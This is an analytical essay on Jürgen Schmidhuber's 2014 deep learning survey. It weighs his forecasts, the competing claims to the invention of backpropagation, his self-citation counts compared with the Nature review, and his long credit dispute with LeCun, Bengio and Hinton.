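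Schmidhuber calls this the first superhuman visual pattern recognition, but limits the claim to this task. The images were small (48 by 48 pixels) and showed only traffic signs, and he concedes that small children were still much better at recognising things in general.

In 2012, similar networks from the group won contests in finding dividing cells in breast tissue and in tracing nerve cell membranes in microscope images. The same year, AlexNet had the best result on ImageNet, a much broader collection of photographs. In 2013, Alex Graves, a former member of Schmidhuber's group, worked with Hinton and another colleague in Toronto on a stack of LSTM networks. It set a record on TIMIT, a test of recognising speech sounds, with an error rate of 17.7%, compared with 26.7% for a deep belief network three years earlier.

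### The view from 2014

By 2014, most of the contest wins and records that Schmidhuber lists had come from two supervised methods. LSTM was used for sequences, and convolutional networks with max-pooling, run on graphics cards, were used for images. He added that unsupervised pre-training could still be useful in many applications.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced LSTM in most language work, and the leading language models of 2025 and 2026 build on it. A transformer has no loops. For each word, it computes how relevant the other available words are and combines information from them accordingly, so it can use a word a thousand places back in a single step. Convolutional networks lasted longer in image recognition, but transformers have since replaced them in much of that field too. Pre-training also returned on a far larger scale. Language models first train on huge amounts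 of unlabelled writing to predict the next piece of text, which is the same kind of task that each level of the 1991 stack had to learn.

Schmidhuber's first forecast was that deep networks would soon learn to direct their attention to the relevant parts of their data. He was right about the importance of attention, which "Attention Is All You Need" made the basis of the transformer. He was less accurate about the method, since he expected networks to learn by reinforcement where to look next, much as eyes move across a scene. A transformer weighs all positions available to it at once, and it learns to do so mainly through backpropagation.

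His second forecast was that many networks would save energy as brains do, by keeping few neurons active at a time and most connections short. The first part has happened in many large language models, which now contain "experts", blocks of weights of which only a few are used for any given piece of text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has about 117 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion of them for each piece. The part about short connections has not happened. Schmidhuber expected networks to arrange themselves in space so that parts with related tasks lie close together, but engineers still decide how to spread a model across chips, and the chips use a great deal of power.

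For the more distant future, he suggested general learning algorithms that improve themselves in provably optimal ways. One example is his own Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues built a system named after it, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code of a programming assistant. It tests each change on programming tasks instead of requiring a proof.

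## Does the survey give its author's laboratory too much credit?

To say that Schmidhuber favours his own laboratory is to claim both that its work takes up a large share of the survey and that the share is larger than the work deserves. Counting references can test the first claim, but the second depends on what people mean by credit. They may credit the researcher who first stated an idea, the one who first applied it to neural networks, the one who made it work on a hard problem, or the one who persuaded everybody else to use it, and for backpropagation these were different people.

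### Who invented backpropagation?

Schmidhuber starts with engineers who studied how to steer a system, such as an aircraft in flight, through many stages. A small change early in a flight affects everything that follows. Around 1960, Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson calculated such effects by working backwards from the final result, one stage at a time. In 1962, Stuart Dreyfus derived the method using only the chain rule, the calculus rule for multiplying slopes along a series of steps.

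These methods passed the error signal between neighbouring stages through a full table of slopes, called a Jacobian matrix:

$$\delta_l = J_l^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1},$$

where $J_l$ has an entry for every pair of values in stages $l$ and $l+1$. If each stage has 1,000 values, the table has a million entries. Suppose that each value depends on only ten values in the stage before. Then 990,000 of the entries are zero, and multiplying by them is wasted work. The early methods also made no explicit provision for links that skip a stage.

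Seppo Linnainmaa dealt with both problems in his 1970 master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. His procedure follows only the links that exist, whatever their pattern, and he included a working program. He did not mention neural networks. Mathematicians call the procedure the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, and a 2012 history of it by the mathematician Andreas Griewank also gives Linnainmaa a prominent place.

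Paul Werbos discussed neural networks in his 1974 thesis, but Schmidhuber credits Werbos's 1981 paper with first applying efficient backpropagation to them. David Parker and Yann LeCun followed with related work in 1985. A year later, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in experiments that hidden units trained with backpropagation learn useful features of the data.

| Kind of credit | Who receives it in the survey |
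|---|---|
| Stating the idea for systems with many stages | Kelley (1960), Bryson (1961) |
| Stating it efficiently for any pattern of links | Linnainmaa (1970) |
| Applying it to neural networks | Werbos (1981) |
| Showing what hidden units learn, and spreading the method | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) |

The first two rows show that even "stating the idea" can be ambiguous. Schmidhuber suggests in brackets that Linnainmaa's improvements may have seemed obvious to engineers in the 1960s. If they did, Kelley and Bryson have the better claim to the invention, and Linnainmaa's achievement was to write it down in its general form.

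The survey's treatment of the 1986 work is accurate but brief. Schmidhuber says it contributed significantly to the "popularisation" of backpropagation, a word that suggests publicity more than discovery, although he does mention the experiments. In a public reply to Schmidhuber in 2020, Hinton said he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that his contribution was to show clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations. Schmidhuber had argued in 2015 that such results were made possible by computers that were 10,000 times faster than those of the 1960s at the same price. That is a fair point about timing, but other researchers had similar computers in 1986 and had not produced the same demonstration.

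### Counting the references

Schmidhuber wrote or co-wrote 94 of the 888 works in the survey's bibliography, 24 of them alone. In the table below, each work counts for all its authors, including those shortened to "et al.", but not for people who only edited the volume it appeared in. The same rule applies to the *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton.

| Author | Schmidhuber's survey (888 works) | *Nature* review (103 works) |
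|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber | 94 (10.6%) | 2 (1.9%) |
| Hinton | 28 (3.2%) | 15 (14.6%) |
| LeCun | 20 (2.3%) | 19 (18.4%) |
| Yoshua Bengio | 19 (2.1%) | 18 (17.5%) |
| At least one of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio | 66 (7.4%) | 51 (49.5%) |

Schmidhuber cites himself more often than he cites his three best-known rivals, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, combined. But they wrote about half of the works cited in their own *Nature* review, "Deep learning", and each has a larger share of its bibliography than Schmidhuber has of his survey's. "Deep learning" cites him twice, once for LSTM and once for the traffic sign networks.

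The comparison is limited because a short review has room for few references, and its authors naturally chose many from work they knew. Schmidhuber also covers reinforcement learning and the search for short programs, fields in which his group published a lot. His 94 entries include conference and journal versions of the same research, which raises the count. But they leave out his group's work that he did not co-author, such as Sepp Hochreiter's thesis on vanishing gradients.

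A count like this can't show whether the share is deserved. It treats a work discussed over several paragraphs the same as one listed among thirty in a bracket. A share of 10.6% would be too low if the laboratory had produced a quarter of the field's important ideas, and far too high if it had produced a fiftieth.

The survey's use of space is better evidence than its reference list. Six of the 22 dated entries in the main history (27%) are mainly about work by Schmidhuber, his students or his group: vanishing gradients, the 1991 stack, LSTM, the handwriting contests of 2009, the digit record of 2010 and the image networks of 2011. The group's share of the references is well below that.

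### Where the survey leans towards Lugano

Much of the space the survey gives to its author's laboratory is easy to justify. In 2014, LSTM was setting records in speech recognition and helping to improve machine translation. Schmidhuber's rivals LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also thought highly of it, and a bibliography note in their 2015 review "Deep Learning" calls it a crucial ingredient in recent advances with recurrent networks. They also cite Hochreiter's German-language thesis on vanishing gradients alongside Bengio's 1994 paper on the same problem.

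The treatment of image recognition is harder to defend. Schmidhuber devotes eight paragraphs to his group's 2011 networks, including a comparison with the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. AlexNet's 2012 result gets two sentences, one of which is about the size of the images. He describes AlexNet as an ensemble of "GPU-MPCNNs", his abbreviation for max-pooling convolutional networks on graphics cards, and refers the reader back to the entry on his own group. A newcomer could easily conclude that AlexNet was an application of a method from Schmidhuber's laboratory. The networks were of the same general type, but Alex Krizhevsky had written his own program and trained the network on ImageNet. AlexNet also did more than any other result to convert computer vision researchers to deep learning, and two sentences are too few to credit it for making the method work and spreading it.

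Schmidhuber also often describes other people's methods by their relation to his own. He writes that deep belief networks are "in a certain sense less general" than his 1991 stack, which can process sequences. But a deep belief network can generate new examples, such as images of handwritten digits. When he calls his own stack "generative", he is referring instead to its ability to rebuild a sequence from its compressed code. Each system therefore has an advantage, but the survey's comparison mentions only that of his stack.

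The case of the Helmholtz machine is weaker still. Peter Dayan, Hinton and two colleagues published it in 1995. It has one network that learns to recognise patterns in data and another that learns to generate data, and each helps to train the other without labels. Schmidhuber says that it may be viewed as an unsupervised variant of his "Neural Heat Exchanger", which has two deep networks side by side. The input enters one network, and the correct answer enters the other from the opposite end. Each layer learns to resemble both the layer before it and the adjacent layer of the other network, so that the input gradually "heats up" into the answer.

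Schmidhuber's evidence for the connection is a personal communication from Dayan in 1994. Dayan co-invented the Helmholtz machine, so his opinion matters, but readers cannot see what he wrote or whether he meant more than a resemblance. Schmidhuber described the heat exchanger in talks from 1990 onwards but did not publish it until 1996, a year after the Helmholtz machine, so his claim to have been first depends on the talks. The survey reports no experiments with the heat exchanger, and it is doubtful that the design belongs in a history of successful methods.

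A third example is flat minimum search, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. It looks for weights that can change slightly without increasing the error. In a short section on recent techniques, Schmidhuber relates it to three newer methods. One is dropout, which Hinton's group developed and which switches off randomly chosen units during training. He compares dropout with older ways of adding noise to a network, which he credits to Stephen Hanson and others, and then compares these with flat minimum search. The similarities are real, and flat minima became a popular research topic a few years after the survey. But such an indirect similarity does not show that anyone who worked on dropout drew on flat minimum search.

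### What can be said in its defence

On the first page, Schmidhuber writes that his "special familiarity" with his own group's work "surely" introduced a bias. This warning is useful but incomplete. He attributes the bias to knowing that work best, and does not mention that he had an interest in how readers judged it. He also does not say which passages readers should distrust. He did invite corrections to his drafts, and specialists had almost six months to object.

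Schmidhuber's account of the years before 1990 gives most of the credit to people outside his group, including Ivakhnenko, Fukushima, Linnainmaa, Werbos and LeCun. He had little credit to lose by naming the earliest pioneers, because they had done their work before his career began. But he did give up some credit by calling Dana Ballard's stack of autoencoders, which came four years before his own stack, perhaps the first study of unsupervised pre-training.

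Schmidhuber also looks for precursors when his own group has nothing to gain. In 2008, Bengio and colleagues introduced denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore damaged data. Schmidhuber points out that Sven Behnke, who was not in his group, had trained networks to repair damaged images in 2001.

Schmidhuber plays down his group's achievements in some passages. He writes that, given all the earlier work on convolutional networks, his group's fast versions "are not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", only a commercially relevant one in efficient coding. He applies the same standard to the 1986 work on backpropagation, separating an old method from its later success on better computers. He also calls LSTM "no panacea" and gives a dated entry in the survey to a training method from Toronto that outperformed LSTM on several tasks.

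Few critics have published objections to the survey itself. The best-known disputes concern claims Schmidhuber made elsewhere. In 2016, for example, he interrupted a tutorial by Ian Goodfellow on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. Schmidhuber considered his own work from the early 1990s a precursor, and Goodfellow disagreed. The survey describes one method from that work, in which two networks compete, but does not mention generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow had invented only a few months earlier.

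### The critique of the *Nature* review

In June 2015, a few weeks after the *Nature* review appeared, Schmidhuber published a nine-point critique of it. Most of the critique's references came from his survey. He argued that an inventor should get credit for inventing a method and a populariser for popularising it, and that machine learning should follow the custom of mathematics. A mathematician who uses someone else's proof technique has to say so, and one who rediscovers a known result has to acknowledge the earlier work as soon as the overlap becomes clear.

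Schmidhuber objected first that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton did not mention Ivakhnenko, and second that they discussed backpropagation without naming its inventors. Their bibliography supports both points, since it contains nothing by Ivakhnenko, Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus or Linnainmaa. For the origins of backpropagation, they cite Werbos's thesis, Parker's report, a paper by LeCun and the 1986 work that Hinton co-wrote. Schmidhuber objected that Werbos's thesis did not yet contain Linnainmaa's efficient form of the method.

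Lack of space is a poor excuse for these omissions, since a reference to Linnainmaa would have taken two lines and the authors found room for 51 works of their own. But Schmidhuber went too far when he wrote that they failed to credit the field's pioneers. They cite Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine, Fukushima's image network and the studies of the visual cortex that inspired it, as well as Hochreiter and LSTM. Schmidhuber also referred to the publicity machines of Google and Facebook, which had hired Hinton and LeCun, and this made it easier to treat his critique as a personal quarrel.

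LeCun's best-known response was about Schmidhuber himself. In a 2016 email to *The New York Times*, LeCun described him as obsessed with recognition and said that he kept claiming credit he did not deserve. LeCun did not answer the points about Ivakhnenko and Linnainmaa there. In 2022, after Schmidhuber criticised another of his papers, LeCun declined to argue over some 160 references and asked him to name the four publications that mattered most. This was reasonable, because a long list of references can show that similar ideas were already circulating, but a reader needs the closest precedents to judge whether a particular contribution was new.

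### What Schmidhuber has changed since

Schmidhuber has kept revising his history. In a message to a machine learning mailing list, Schmidhuber (2022), in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, announced the third version of a critique of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, which had gone to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. He again asked experts to send additions directly to him, as he had done with the survey. Together with his 2021 page on the image contests, the message shows how far he had moved from some of the survey's attributions:

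| Idea | Credit in the survey | Credit in his later histories |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in convolutional networks | LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | Alex Waibel, 1987 |
| Max-pooling | Juyang Weng and colleagues, 1992 | Kouichi Yamaguchi and colleagues, 1990 |
| Rectified linear units | Jitendra Malik and Pietro Perona, 1990, for a similar unit | Fukushima, 1969 |
| Useful internal representations learned by gradient descent | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Shun-ichi Amari and his student Saito, 1967 |
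| Recurrent networks that store patterns | Günther Palm, 1980, and John Hopfield, 1982, among others | Amari, 1972 |

A rectified linear unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and it has become one of the most common units in deep networks. The survey already cited Amari's 1967 paper, but only in a long list of works on gradient descent. It did not cite his 1972 paper. Schmidhuber now describes the 1972 paper as a learning version of a model that the physicists Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising developed in the 1920s to explain magnetism.

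Schmidhuber now also draws attention to a network that Rosenblatt built around 1960, with fixed random weights into the hidden layer and adjustable weights into the output. The network has a depth of only 1 by the survey's measure, like the other early networks.

None of these changes benefits Schmidhuber's laboratory directly, but several weaken the claims of people he has criticised. The new date for convolutional networks predates LeCun's work, and Amari's experiments predate Hinton's. The Waibel correction is more mixed, because Hinton co-wrote a 1989 article with Waibel's team on the same kind of network. The *Nature* review cites that article, which makes it the better guide on this point despite its much shorter bibliography. The survey cites only a later article by Waibel, Hinton and Kevin Lang, and treats it as a way of handling time lags.

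The dispute has continued into 2026. When Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, Schmidhuber accused them of republishing the ideas of Amari, Ivakhnenko and others without credit. Amari's claim has other support, since researchers had long spoken of the "Amari-Hopfield" network, though that name credits both men. Schmidhuber has also written a series of notes that trace much of modern AI to his own laboratory in 1991. One concerns a network that learned to rapidly change the weights of another network. In 2021, he and two colleagues showed that this approach is mathematically equivalent to a simplified transformer, which lacks a normalising step of the standard design. He now presents the 1991 network as an early transformer of this kind. His original paper on that network is not among the 888 works the survey cites, so in 2014 he apparently did not consider it essential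 to the history of deep learning.
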